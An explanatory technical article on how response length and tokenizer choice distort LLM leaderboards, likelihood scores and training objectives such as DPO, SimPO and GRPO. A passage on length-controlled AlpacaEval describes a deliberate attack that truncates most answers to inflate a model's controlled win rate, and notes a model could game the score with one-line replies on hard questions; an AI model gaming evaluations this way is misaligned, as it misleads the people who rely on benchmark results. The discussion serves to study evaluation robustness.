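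A model can still raise its length-controlled score by changing the length of its responses. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to obey word limits, then varied the limits. The model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%. At the best length, it scored about as well as Mistral Medium.

The correction is also less reliable for models whose answers are nearly always longer than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the regression needs both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval does not check for them. One model in that study wrote an average of 1,883 more characters after training. If few of its answers were as short as the baseline's, the controlled score would depend mainly on the assumed shape of the length term, with little data to test it.

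### Style control in Chatbot Arena

The human voters on Chatbot Arena also tend to favour long answers. *Does style matter?* describes a correction that LMSYS, the group that started the site, introduced in August 2024.

Arena ratings come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength *β* and predicts

P(A beats B) = logistic(*β*<sub>A</sub> − *β*<sub>B</sub>).

Style control adds four features to the difference in strengths: the length of the answer in tokens and the numbers of Markdown headers, bold passages and lists. The regression estimates the strengths and the effects of style together, and the ranking uses only the strengths. For length, the feature is

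(*T*<sub>A</sub> − *T*<sub>B</sub>) / (*T*<sub>A</sub> + *T*<sub>B</sub>),

which LMSYS then normalizes. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two differences as equal.

In LMSYS's regression, length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above those for lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If the normalization gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, a rise of one standard deviation in the length feature increases the odds of winning by about 28%, which would split the votes between two equally strong models 56% to 44%. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists tend to be long.

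Some models' ranks changed substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 15th with length control alone and to 18th with all four features. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 8th with length control and to 11th with all four. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 14th with length control and to 10th with all four.

LMSYS called this a first version and planned to extend it to every category of prompt, so the features and coefficients on the current leaderboard may differ from those of 2024.

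### Scale AI's version

SEAL Showdown is a similar leaderboard from the data company Scale AI. Users of its chat application occasionally see two answers side by side and choose between them. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a Bradley–Terry model with controls for length, Markdown and loading time. The length feature is the difference between the two answers' token counts, *T*<sub>A</sub> − *T*<sub>B</sub>.

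Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the opposing answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These win rates are uncorrected, so they include real differences in quality. With length control alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. The Gemini models had the highest average token counts.

### Which units the leaderboards use

| System | Length feature | Unit | Tokenizer |
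|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Standardized difference, then tanh | Probably characters | None |
| Arena style control, 2024 | Difference divided by sum, then normalized | Tokens | Not named |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Difference | Tokens | Not named |

Dubois and colleagues do not name their unit of length, but the lengths on their leaderboard are almost certainly in characters. The leaderboard lists an average of 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo, and *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the same model's average as 324 words on the same benchmark. That is 6.3 units per word, which is about right for characters in English and far too many for tokens. The ratio is also 6.3 for Claude 3 Opus, and it is 6.1 for Mistral Large. The regression most likely uses the same counts.

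A second clue is that the benchmark's measure of how often a judge prefers the longer answer includes only pairs whose lengths differ by more than 30 characters, according to Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, which reproduces the project's documentation.

LMSYS and Scale AI both measure response length in tokens but don't name the tokenizer. Both have the text of every visible answer, so they could easily count tokens in all of them with one reference tokenizer, which is the more natural choice for comparing models. They could instead use the token counts that providers report, which may include hidden reasoning.

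Three Claude models on Scale AI's leaderboard each appear with and without extended thinking. Controlling for length raised all three versions without thinking in the ranking and lowered all three with it. Claude Opus 4, for example, rose from 6th to 3rd without thinking and fell from 6th to 8th with it. The tokenizer cannot explain the difference, because each pair is the same model. The thinking versions may write longer answers, or the token counts may include their reasoning, in which case the control would penalize text that the voters did not judge. The report does not explain how Scale AI counts tokens, so the cause is unclear.

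### Changing the reference tokenizer

If a leaderboard switches to a reference tokenizer that produces *k* times as many tokens for every answer, the Arena feature stays the same:

(*kT*<sub>A</sub> − *kT*<sub>B</sub>) / (*kT*<sub>A</sub> + *kT*<sub>B</sub>) = (*T*<sub>A</sub> − *T*<sub>B</sub>) / (*T*<sub>A</sub> + *T*<sub>B</sub>).

AlpacaEval's feature is also unchanged, because the difference in length and its standard deviation are both multiplied by *k*. In the earlier example, lengths of 2,400 and 1,800 characters with a standard deviation of 600 gave tanh(1). At exactly four characters per token, the lengths would be 600 and 450 tokens with a standard deviation of 150, which also gives tanh(1).

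Scale AI's feature grows by the factor *k*, and its coefficient shrinks by the same factor, as in the regressions on judges' scores. The models' strengths and ranks therefore stay the same.

Other corrections can lack this property. Dubois and colleagues also tried dividing each model's win rate by a logistic function of its average length difference, with a scaling constant called a temperature. Because that constant is in units of length, an evaluator who switched from characters to tokens without adjusting it would calculate different scores for the same verdicts.

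Switching between real tokenizers does not change the length of every text by the same factor, so the invariance is only approximate. It should still hold well for pairs of English prose answers counted with a modern tokenizer.

### What native counts would do

Suppose Arena counted each answer with the tokenizer of the model that wrote it. The following derivation is hypothetical, since LMSYS does not report doing so. It starts from an identity:

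(*T*<sub>A</sub> − *T*<sub>B</sub>) / (*T*<sub>A</sub> + *T*<sub>B</sub>) = tanh(½ ln(*T*<sub>A</sub> / *T*<sub>B</sub>)).

For moderate differences, tanh(*z*) is close to *z*. Since *T* = *C* / *r*, the feature is then approximately

½ ln(*C*<sub>A</sub> / *C*<sub>B</sub>) − ½ (ln *r*<sub>A</sub> − ln *r*<sub>B</sub>).

The part with *C* is the difference in character length, which the evaluator wants to control for. The part with *r* comes from the tokenizers. If each model's characters per token are constant, the *r* part has the same value in every contest between A and B, so the regression absorbs it into its estimates of their strengths.

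Let *γ* be the length coefficient and *s* the standard deviation of the feature before normalization. Compared with a ranking that measures length in characters, each model's strength shifts by

(*γ* / 2*s*) ln *r*.

Controlling for length in tokens favours models with more characters per token, because the correction estimates what would happen if both answers had the same number of tokens. If model A's tokens hold 25% more characters than model B's, A's answer would then be 25% longer in characters. Voters tend to favour longer answers, so A would still benefit from the extra text.

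With *γ* = 0.25, an assumed *s* of 0.3 and a 25% difference in characters per token, the shift is

0.25 / 0.6 × ln 1.25 = 0.093

in log-odds. On the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, that is about 16 points. LMSYS does not publish *s*, so the table gives the shift for three possible values. A value of 0.3 means that in a typical pair one answer has nearly twice as many tokens as the other.

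| Difference in characters per token | *s* = 0.2 | *s* = 0.3 | *s* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| 25% | 24 points | 16 points | 12 points |
| 42% | 38 points | 25 points | 19 points |

The 4% row matches the range Chiu found in English among tokenizers with at least 100,000 vocabulary entries. The 42% row matches Willison's count of an English text with the Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 tokenizers. So if Sonnet 5 wrote the same English answers as Sonnet 4.6 and got the same votes, native counts could put its rating about 25 points lower.

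A shift of 16 points can matter because it is close to the gaps between top models. In September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led SEAL Showdown by 19 points over Claude Opus 4.1, which led the next model by about 19. The approximation is accurate when the two answers are similar in length, but it overstates the shift when they are not. If A's answer has three times as many characters as B's, the effect of a 25% tokenizer difference is about a fifth smaller than the approximation predicts.

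Native counts would affect Scale AI's feature differently, because the error in *T*<sub>A</sub> − *T*<sub>B</sub> grows with answer length. In a constructed example, two models average 4.5 and 3.6 characters per token. If both write 900 characters, their counts are 200 and 250 tokens, a false difference of 50. If both write 3,600 characters, the false difference is 200.

Scale AI's win rates give a rough estimate of how this would affect ratings. If the 13% of contests that neither side won were ties, and each tie counts as half a win, an extra 1,000 tokens is associated with an increase of about 0.5 in the log-odds of winning. A false difference of 50 tokens would then correspond to about 4 Elo points, and one of 200 tokens to about 18. The true effect of length may be smaller, because these win rates also reflect quality. But a tokenizer that produces many tokens would still lower a model's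 rating more if the model also wrote long answers.

For AlpacaEval, native token counts would make the problem of missing short answers worse. A model's answers could have as many characters as the baseline's but more tokens on every instruction. The regression would then have no pairs with equal token counts to fit.

### Code and other languages

Even with a single reference tokenizer, the number of characters per token varies with the text. This variation cancels in Arena's feature if it affects both answers equally. For example, if a user asks for a Python function and both models return only code, both answers have few characters per token and the ratio of their lengths hardly changes.

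The variation does not cancel if one model answers in prose and the other adds a long block of code. Code takes more tokens per character, so the second answer looks longer in tokens than it would in characters, and its model gets less credit for winning. If a model's answers averaged 10% fewer characters per token than its opponents' for this reason, it would lose about 8 points by the formula above with *s* = 0.3. Arena's other controls do not correct for this, because they cover headers, bold text and lists but not code blocks or tables.

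Answers in different languages are a more extreme case. Nguyen and colleagues' English answers averaged 5.0 characters per token, and their Norwegian answers to English questions averaged 3.1. At those rates, if a user gets a 1,550-character answer in each language, the English one has 310 tokens and the Norwegian one has 500. Arena's feature is then 0.23 in favour of the Norwegian answer. With the same *γ* and *s* as before, the correction treats that answer as having a 34-point Elo advantage, although both answers are equally long in characters.

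If both answers are in Norwegian, the ratio is nearly unaffected, but Scale AI's difference in tokens changes. A gap of 1,000 characters is 200 tokens in English and 323 in Norwegian, so using the same coefficient per token implies a larger effect per character in Norwegian. About 35% of the prompts on SEAL Showdown are in languages other than English. A separate coefficient for each language would solve this if there were enough votes to estimate it.

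Random variation in characters per token also weakens the estimated length effect, as it does in tests of judges, so the correction removes too little of the effect of length. This should be a small problem for Arena. With *s* = 0.3, the spread in log length is about 0.6, and a spread of 0.1 in log characters per token would reduce the coefficient by about 3%.

### Does the correction remove real quality?

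LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length and quality may be positively correlated. Its example is a question that requires reasoning, where explaining the steps makes the answer both longer and better. Correcting for length then removes some of the credit for the explanation.

The regression cannot distinguish this case from padding because its only measure of quality is the votes. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable way for a model to influence the judge. This is an assumption about what the score should measure, and votes alone cannot confirm it.

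"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tests a deliberate attack that exploits this confusion. The attack cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the rest and about as long as the baseline's. The short answers were all bad, so the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted that the model would do well at equal length. The model's win rate rose from 3.7% without length control to 25.9% with it. The published method adds a penalty that discourages a large length coefficient, which reduced the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw score.

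The same thing could happen without an attack. A model that gives a one-line reply whenever it cannot answer correctly would have short, poor answers on the hard instructions and longer, better ones elsewhere. Length control would then attribute part of its failure on the hard instructions to short length and adjust its score upward.

The length correction raised AlpacaEval's agreement with Chatbot Arena, which is some evidence that it helps more than it harms. Agreement should have fallen if the correction mainly removed real differences in quality. The Arena voters in that comparison also favour long answers, so the result suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, rewarded length more than they did. It does not show that rankings should give no credit for length.

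People who rated answers for the AlpacaEval project chose the longer one in 64% of pairs with a clear difference in length. The project's main GPT-4 judge at the time chose it in 68%. If people chose longer answers because they were more useful, most of the judge's preference for length is justified and a full correction goes too far. The maintainers suspect that the human preference partly results from a flaw in how they collected the ratings, because their raters often favoured style over factual accuracy.

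Experiments could separate the two explanations better than regressions can. LMSYS planned randomized trials of the effect of length and formatting. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* proposes avoiding the problem by telling the model how long its answer should be. Its version of AlpacaEval adds a word limit to each instruction, and an answer over the limit loses automatically. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time.

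A stated length limit is a request that a user might make, and it removes the need to assume that both answers should be equally long. The limit has to be in a unit that the user understands. The benchmark counts words, excluding punctuation, so the models' tokenizers do not affect the score.

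## Dividing by token count in likelihood scores and training objectives

Some multiple-choice scores, perplexity and several training objectives divide by the number of tokens, so changing the tokenizer changes their values. A judge's verdict, by contrast, stays the same whichever unit the evaluator uses for length.

These scores and objectives all start from log-likelihood. A language model gives each token a probability based on the text before it, and the log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the natural logarithms of those probabilities, measured in nats. A token with probability 0.5 contributes −0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 contributes −4.61. No token can contribute more than zero, so longer texts usually have lower log-likelihoods.

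### Scoring multiple-choice answers

Some multiple-choice tests do not ask the model to write anything. The evaluator calculates a score for each answer from its log-likelihood after the question, and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* describes four ways to do this. EleutherAI is the research group behind the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a widely used program for running benchmarks. For an answer *a* to a question *q*, the scores are:

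- summed: log P(*a* | *q*)
- per token: log P(*a* | *q*) / number of tokens in *a*
- per byte: log P(*a* | *q*) / number of bytes in *a*
- relative to the answer alone: log P(*a* | *q*) − log P(*a*).

The summed score tends to favour short answers. Dividing by length is meant to correct this, and in most of their tests GPT-3's developers divided by the token count.

In a constructed example, the question is why bread dough rises, and the answers are "It gets warm." and "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide." Two models have different tokenizers, but each answer has the same log-likelihood under both models. Both tokenizers split the first answer into four tokens. The second answer takes seven tokens with tokenizer 1 and nine with tokenizer 2.

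| Score | "It gets warm." | "Yeast gives off carbon dioxide." | Chosen answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | −8.4 | −15.5 | Warm |
| Per token, tokenizer 1 | −2.10 | −2.21 | Warm |
| Per token, tokenizer 2 | −2.10 | −1.72 | Yeast |
| Per byte (13 and 31 bytes) | −0.65 | −0.50 | Yeast |

The first model gets the question wrong under the per-token score and the second gets it right, although the two models give each answer the same probability. The second tokenizer spreads the same loss over more tokens, which lowers the average loss per token. EleutherAI says it left the per-token score out of the harness because the score depends on the tokenizer.

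The log-likelihood per token equals the log-likelihood per character times *r*, the answer's average number of characters per token. The same answer therefore scores highest on both measures if *r* is the same for every option. In the example, tokenizer 1 averages 3.25 characters per token on the first answer and 4.43 on the second. Differences of this size are likely in short answers, where one unusual word can add several tokens.

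### What the harness divides by

According to EleutherAI's *scoring and metrics*, the harness reports two results for multiple-choice tests by default: "acc", from the summed score, and "acc_norm", from a score divided by length. Sources differ on whether that length is in bytes or characters. "Multiple choice normalization" and *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, both say that acc_norm divides by bytes. But the source code in EleutherAI's current documentation divides by characters and has a separate measure, "acc_bytes", for bytes.

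Neither dividing by characters nor dividing by bytes uses the token count. The discrepancy between them hardly matters in English, where almost every character takes one byte, but it can matter when the answers mix scripts. Four digits and four Chinese characters have the same length in characters, but in UTF-8 the digits take four bytes and the Chinese characters usually take 12. Dividing by bytes instead of characters therefore moves the Chinese answer's score closer to zero and makes the model more likely to choose it.

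*OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, specifies how to score answers on each benchmark. For five benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, it divides an answer's score by the number of characters. For three others, it compares the answer's score with the score the same answer gets without the question. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) applies the same rules to all eight. The comparison does not need a unit of length, but the model has to process each answer twice.

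For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, *OLMES* specifies the summed score. Some models do slightly better when the evaluator divides by characters, but only because "yes" has one more letter than "no". For example, log-likelihoods of −1.5 for "yes" and −1.2 for "no" become −0.5 and −0.6 per character, so the model's answer changes from "no" to "yes".

Changing the unit does not solve every problem with length normalization. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often overcorrects and favours longer answers. One likely reason is that later parts of an answer are easier to predict. After "carbon", the word "dioxide" adds little loss but adds its full length to the divisor.

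Oostermeijer's alternative, Bayesian accuracy, starts with an explicit assumption about how likely answers of each length are and calculates each answer's probability from that assumption. It needs no further model runs and showed less length bias than the summed or length-normalized scores across the benchmarks tested.

### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. If the total loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed and the text has *N* tokens, then

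perplexity = e<sup>total loss / *N*</sup>.

In a constructed example, two models each have a total loss of 300 nats on the same 400-byte text. One model's tokenizer splits the text into 100 tokens and the other's splits it into 120.

| | 100 tokens | 120 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 3.0 nats | 2.5 nats |
| Perplexity | 20.1 | 12.2 |
| Bits per byte | 1.08 | 1.08 |

The second model's perplexity is 39% lower, although both models predict the text equally well. Bits per byte avoids this problem because it divides by the size of the text:

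bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2) = 300 / (400 × 0.693) = 1.08.

The factor ln 2 converts nats to bits. The harness reports bits per byte automatically for running text, along with perplexity per byte and per word.

Taylor and McCoy propose a measure that keeps the familiar scale of perplexity. They divide every model's total loss by the token count from one reference tokenizer. If a model's own tokenizer produces *n* tokens and the reference produces *n*<sub>ref</sub>, then

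normalized perplexity = perplexity<sup>*n* / *n*<sub>ref</sub></sup>.

If the example above uses the 100-token count as the reference, the second model's normalized perplexity is 12.2<sup>1.2</sup>, or 20.1, the same as the first model's.

They calculated it for 18 models on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, with Llama 3's tokenizer as the reference. The table shows four of the models.

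| Model | Tokens compared with Llama 3 | Perplexity | Normalized perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | +13.8% | 4.10 | 4.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +2.1% | 4.74 | 4.90 |
| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | +3.5% | 6.26 | 6.68 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 6.40 | 6.40 |

Mixtral has a lower perplexity than Gemma before normalization and a higher perplexity afterward. The order of the Qwen and Llama models also reverses, as does the order of two other pairs among the 18. Most of the ranking stays the same because the models' losses differ by more than their token counts.

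Normalized perplexity ranks models in the same order as bits per byte, since both divide each model's total loss by a number that is the same for every model. It is easier to interpret for readers used to perplexity, but its values depend on the reference tokenizer, so results from studies with different reference tokenizers cannot be compared directly.

The percentage change also depends on the model's perplexity, not just its tokenizer. Normalization raised the perplexity of Mixtral 8x7B by 21.6% and that of the larger Mixtral 8x22B by 16.3%, although the two have identical token counts. The token ratio is an exponent, so the same ratio changes a higher perplexity by a larger percentage.

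Taylor and McCoy acknowledge that they tested only one dataset and a limited set of models. The results may also depend on how much context each model receives. If an evaluator gives every model the same number of preceding tokens, a model whose tokenizer splits text into more tokens receives less text. This can raise its total loss, and normalizing the perplexity afterwards does not correct for it.

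### The tokenizer also changes the probabilities

The examples so far assume that two models with different tokenizers can give a string the same probability. In practice, the tokenizer affects what a model learns. For example, *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* found an 18-fold effect for strings with their own token.

Frequent strings get their own tokens first, so comparing strings that have a token with strings that do not would be misleading. The study instead used a regression discontinuity design, comparing strings just before and just after the vocabulary cutoff in the order that byte-pair encoding adds them. In the main experiment the vocabulary ended at about 32,000 entries, and the researchers ran byte-pair encoding further to find which entries would have come next. Strings near the cutoff should be similar in other respects, so a sudden drop in probability there is evidence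 of the tokenizer's effect.

The 18-fold figure comes from a 57-million-parameter model, where the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside. In an 850-million-parameter model, the difference was about 1 nat, a factor of 2.7. The effect grew during most of the small model's training and did not appear to shrink in the larger models.

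The paper also proves that the effect would be zero if training always produced a model whose probabilities exactly matched those of the data. The bias therefore comes from imperfect learning rather than from splitting text into tokens. The experiments used mainly small models trained on English, and the estimates apply to strings near the cutoff. The size of the effect in current large models is unknown.

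Bits per byte corrects the divisor but cannot remove this difference in the loss. In a constructed example, two models are identical except that one has no single token for any of ten strings in the 400-byte text, and each of these strings adds 1 nat to that model's loss. Its total loss is 310 nats instead of 300, or 1.12 bits per byte instead of 1.08.

An evaluator comparing how well two finished models predict text should count the extra loss, because it is part of the model's performance. But in a comparison of training data or architectures, the tokenizer is a confounder, and the reliable solution is to train both models with the same tokenizer.

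### Length penalties in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, needs no separate reward model. It compares the model being trained with a reference model, usually a copy from before this stage of training. For a response *y* to a prompt *x*, let

*h*(*y*) = log π(*y* | *x*) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y* | *x*),

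where π and π<sub>ref</sub> are the probabilities that the two models give the response. If *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred response and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one, DPO minimizes

−log σ(*β*[*h*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *h*(*y*<sub>l</sub>)]).

Here σ is the logistic function, and *β* controls how far the model may move from the reference. Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

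DPO can make responses much longer. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained models on dialogues in which the preferred responses averaged only about 5% longer than the rejected ones. The trained model's responses were about twice as long as those in the data.

To prevent this, they subtract a penalty from the reward: *α*|*y*|, where |*y*| is the number of tokens in the response. Following the derivation of DPO with this penalty gives the length-regularized loss

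−log σ(*β*[*h*(*y*<sub>w</sub>) − *h*(*y*<sub>l</sub>)] + *α*[|*y*<sub>w</sub>| − |*y*<sub>l</sub>|]).

The penalty is added rather than subtracted because it accounts for the part of the preference that length alone would explain. The model therefore has less to learn from a pair in which the preferred response is longer.

Suppose *α* is 0.01 and training has just begun, so *h* is zero for both responses. Without the penalty, every pair has a weight of 0.5 in the update. With the penalty, the weight is 0.27 if the preferred response is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter.

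In the experiments, the penalty kept responses much closer to their original length. With GPT-4 as the judge, models trained with the penalty had win rates on the dialogues up to about 20% higher than ordinary DPO models that used a large *β* to keep responses equally short.

### SimPO

SimPO, short for simple preference optimization, also learns from pairs of responses but does not use a reference model. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, define a response's reward as its average log-probability per token multiplied by *β*:

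reward = (*β* / |*y*|) × log π(*y* | *x*).

The loss is then

−log σ(reward of *y*<sub>w</sub> − reward of *y*<sub>l</sub> − *γ*).

The margin *γ* is the amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. Values of 2.0 to 2.5 for *β* and 0.5 to 1.5 for *γ* generally worked well.

When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the length-controlled win rate of one Mistral model on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and the model wrote long, repetitive text. *MDPO* (2025) described SimPO as one of the most popular preference optimization methods.

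The same division works with a reference model. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, divided DPO's *h*(*y*) by the number of tokens and consistently got shorter responses than with ordinary DPO.

SimPO's reward is an average over tokens, so it has the same weakness as the per-token score in multiple-choice tests. If one response in a pair contains a long number that the tokenizer splits into many predictable tokens, its average log-probability rises, and with another tokenizer the other response might have the higher reward.

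### GRPO and its division by length

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of *G* responses to the same question, and each gets a reward, often 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The advantage of response *i* is

*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*R*<sub>i</sub> − group mean) / group standard deviation.

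Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If response *i* has |*o*<sub>i</sub>| tokens, the objective is

(1 / *G*) Σ<sub>i</sub> (1 / |*o*<sub>i</sub>|) Σ<sub>t</sub> *s*<sub>i,t</sub>.

The term *s*<sub>i,t</sub> is the advantage multiplied by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, with a limit on how much large changes in that ratio can raise the term. At the start of an update the ratio is 1, so each token's weight is *A*<sub>i</sub> / (*G*|*o*<sub>i</sub>|).

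Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to the division by |*o*<sub>i</sub>|, the response's token count. It gives shorter correct responses larger updates, which favours brevity, but it also gives longer wrong responses a weaker penalty per token, so the model can learn to write at length when it is wrong. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a separate analysis.

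The constructed group below has two correct responses, each with an advantage of +1, and two wrong responses, each with an advantage of −1. The weights are in units of 1/4,000.

| Response | Tokens | Weight per token in GRPO | Weight when dividing by the group's total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | +2 | +1 |
| Correct | 1,000 | +1 | +1 |
| Wrong | 500 | −2 | −1 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −0.5 | −1 |

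With GRPO, each token in the long wrong response gets a quarter of the penalty of a token in the short wrong one.

Liu and colleagues' version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), replaces |*o*<sub>i</sub>| with a constant, such as the maximum response length, and stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation. In their tests with a small Qwen model on mathematics problems, GRPO's responses kept growing even when reward improvement slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented much of this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. Because the comparison changes both divisions at once, it does not isolate the effect of the length term.

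"Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" also reports that five open-source implementations of PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, divide by response length, although PPO's published formula does not. Researchers can therefore introduce this length bias even if they don't use GRPO.

Correcting the division does not change every result. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the effects of training on correct and on wrong responses, then repeated the experiment with the unbiased version of GRPO and found the same performance trends.

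Current papers use more than one formula. *PrAg-PO* (2026) divides by the total number of tokens in the group, as in the last column of the table, and reports that popular training libraries such as TRL and verl widely use losses of this kind. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still presents GRPO as dividing by the token count of each response. A reader therefore cannot tell from the name "GRPO" alone how a training run treated length.

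### Why settings do not transfer between tokenizers

The value of *α* in length-regularized DPO is a penalty per token. Since a response with *C* characters has *C* / *r* tokens, its penalty is

*α*|*y*| = (*α* / *r*) × *C*,

or *α* / *r* per character. If a developer keeps the same *α* but moves from a tokenizer with 4.5 characters per token to one with 3.6, the penalty for the same text rises by 25%, because 4.5 / 3.6 = 1.25. With *α* = 0.01, a response of 900 characters has a penalty of 2.0 with the first tokenizer and 2.5 with the second. Keeping the original penalty would require an *α* of 0.008.

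The table gives the corresponding changes for the other objectives, derived from the formulas rather than measured in experiments. The derivations assume the new tokenizer produces 25% more tokens for every response, and they ignore tokenization bias and GRPO's limit on large changes.

| Objective | Effect of 25% more tokens for the same text | Adjustment that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Length-regularized DPO | Length penalty 25% larger | Multiply *α* by 0.8 |
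| SimPO | Rewards 20% smaller, with the same margin *γ* | Multiply *β* by 1.25 |
| GRPO, dividing by each response's tokens | Updates 20% smaller | Multiply the objective by 1.25 |
| GRPO, dividing by a fixed constant | None | None |

For SimPO, the adjustment would raise a *β* of 2.0 to 2.5, from the bottom to the top of the range that Meng and colleagues recommend. They also found that a *β* of 10 worked better in some settings, so a 25% error may not do much harm. But two runs with identical settings and different tokenizers would optimize different objectives.

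The last row holds because the log-probabilities of a response's tokens sum to the log-probability of the whole response, however many tokens there are. Replacing |*o*<sub>i</sub>| with a constant therefore removes both the length bias and the tokenizer's effect on the weighting. But if the constant is a maximum length in tokens and the developer raises it by 25% to allow the same amount of text, the updates again become 20% smaller.

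Shrinking all of GRPO's updates by the same factor may matter little, because common optimizers such as Adam largely compensate for the overall size of the updates. Differences in update size between responses are harder to correct. If two wrong responses have the same number of characters but one is full of digits, that one will usually have more tokens, so dividing by token count gives it a smaller update.

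Multiplying *α* by 0.8 is also correct only on average when characters per token vary. Based on Chiu's measurements, an *α* chosen with Llama 3.1's tokenizer would penalize English text about as much with Phi-4's tokenizer, but Hindi text nearly twice as much. No single new *α* would restore both penalties. A penalty per character would stay the same for both languages when the tokenizer changed, though it would still need separate tuning for scripts that express the same content in fewer characters.

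## Measuring length consistently across training runs

Developers track response length during reinforcement learning because longer responses cost more to generate and can be a sign that the model is learning to pad its answers. They usually plot the average number of tokens per response at each training step. The tokenizer stays the same throughout a run, but the number of characters per token can change as the model's writing changes, so this plot can have some of the same problems as a comparison between different models.

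### Token length as a training result

Several recent papers report that training changed response length, measured in tokens. *KAT-V1* (2025), a technical report on a model that learns when to reason at length and when to answer directly, shows the average number of output tokens falling steadily during reinforcement learning. In *ExpThink* (2026), the average response fell from about 8,000 tokens to about 6,300 over roughly 55 training steps.

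*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) compares successive checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the average token count. The paper suggests fitting this line to early checkpoints to compare training methods before the runs finish.

### Separating text from tokens

Since *T* = *C* / *r*, the change in log tokens between two checkpoints is

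Δln *T* = Δln *C* − Δln *r*.

The change in ln *C* measures how much more or less text the model writes. The change in ln *r* shows whether that text has become easier or harder for the tokenizer to compress. The table applies these two measures to a constructed run.

| | Start | End | Change | Change in natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 1,800 | 1,890 | +5% | +0.049 |
| Characters per token | 4.5 | 3.5 | −22% | −0.251 |
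| Tokens | 400 | 540 | +35% | +0.300 |

Responses became a third longer in tokens but only 5% longer in characters. The fall in characters per token accounts for 84% of the increase in log tokens. This fall could happen if a model that used to explain its mathematics in sentences began to write mostly symbols and calculations.

The drop from 4.5 to 3.5 is slightly larger than the gap Roberts and colleagues measured between essays and scientific papers, so it would be a large shift for one run. Published token curves do not include character counts, so they cannot show how large the drift usually is.

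The equation holds exactly for average lengths only if *r* is total characters divided by total tokens, not the average of the individual responses' ratios.

A reference tokenizer does not remove this kind of drift. If the reference were the model's own tokenizer, the measured length would rise by the same 35%.

The equation also helps in judging published results. Tokens fell by 21% in *ExpThink*, so the text could have stayed the same length only if characters per token had risen by 27%. A rise that large is unlikely if the training problems stay similar. If characters per token changed by no more than 10% in either direction, the text became 13% to 29% shorter.

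Drift in characters per token can also change the slope of a line relating accuracy to log tokens, like the one in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*. A tokenizer that produced 30% more tokens for every response would only shift the line sideways. But in a hypothetical case where tokens double during training while characters per token fall by 15%, accuracy rises about 30% more steeply per unit of log characters than per unit of log tokens. The token-based line is still the right one for predicting compute use, one of the uses the paper proposes.

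### Token caps and truncation

Training software cuts off any response that reaches a maximum number of tokens. A truncated response often earns no reward because it has no final answer.

A cap of 4,096 tokens holds about 18,400 characters at 4.5 characters per token but only 14,700 at 3.6. A developer who moves to a base model with the less efficient tokenizer would have to raise the cap to 5,120 tokens to allow the same amount of text. The same cap can also allow less text as a run progresses. In the constructed run above, 4,096 tokens hold about 18,400 characters at the start and 14,300 at the end.

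Caps on response length differ widely between projects. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model, reports that responses settled at about 9,000 tokens in one project with a 24,000-token cap and about 5,000 in another with a 16,000-token cap. A third project, DeepScaleR, raised its cap from 8,000 to 16,000 and then to 24,000. If average length jumps when the cap rises, some of the increase may come from responses that the old cap would have cut off.

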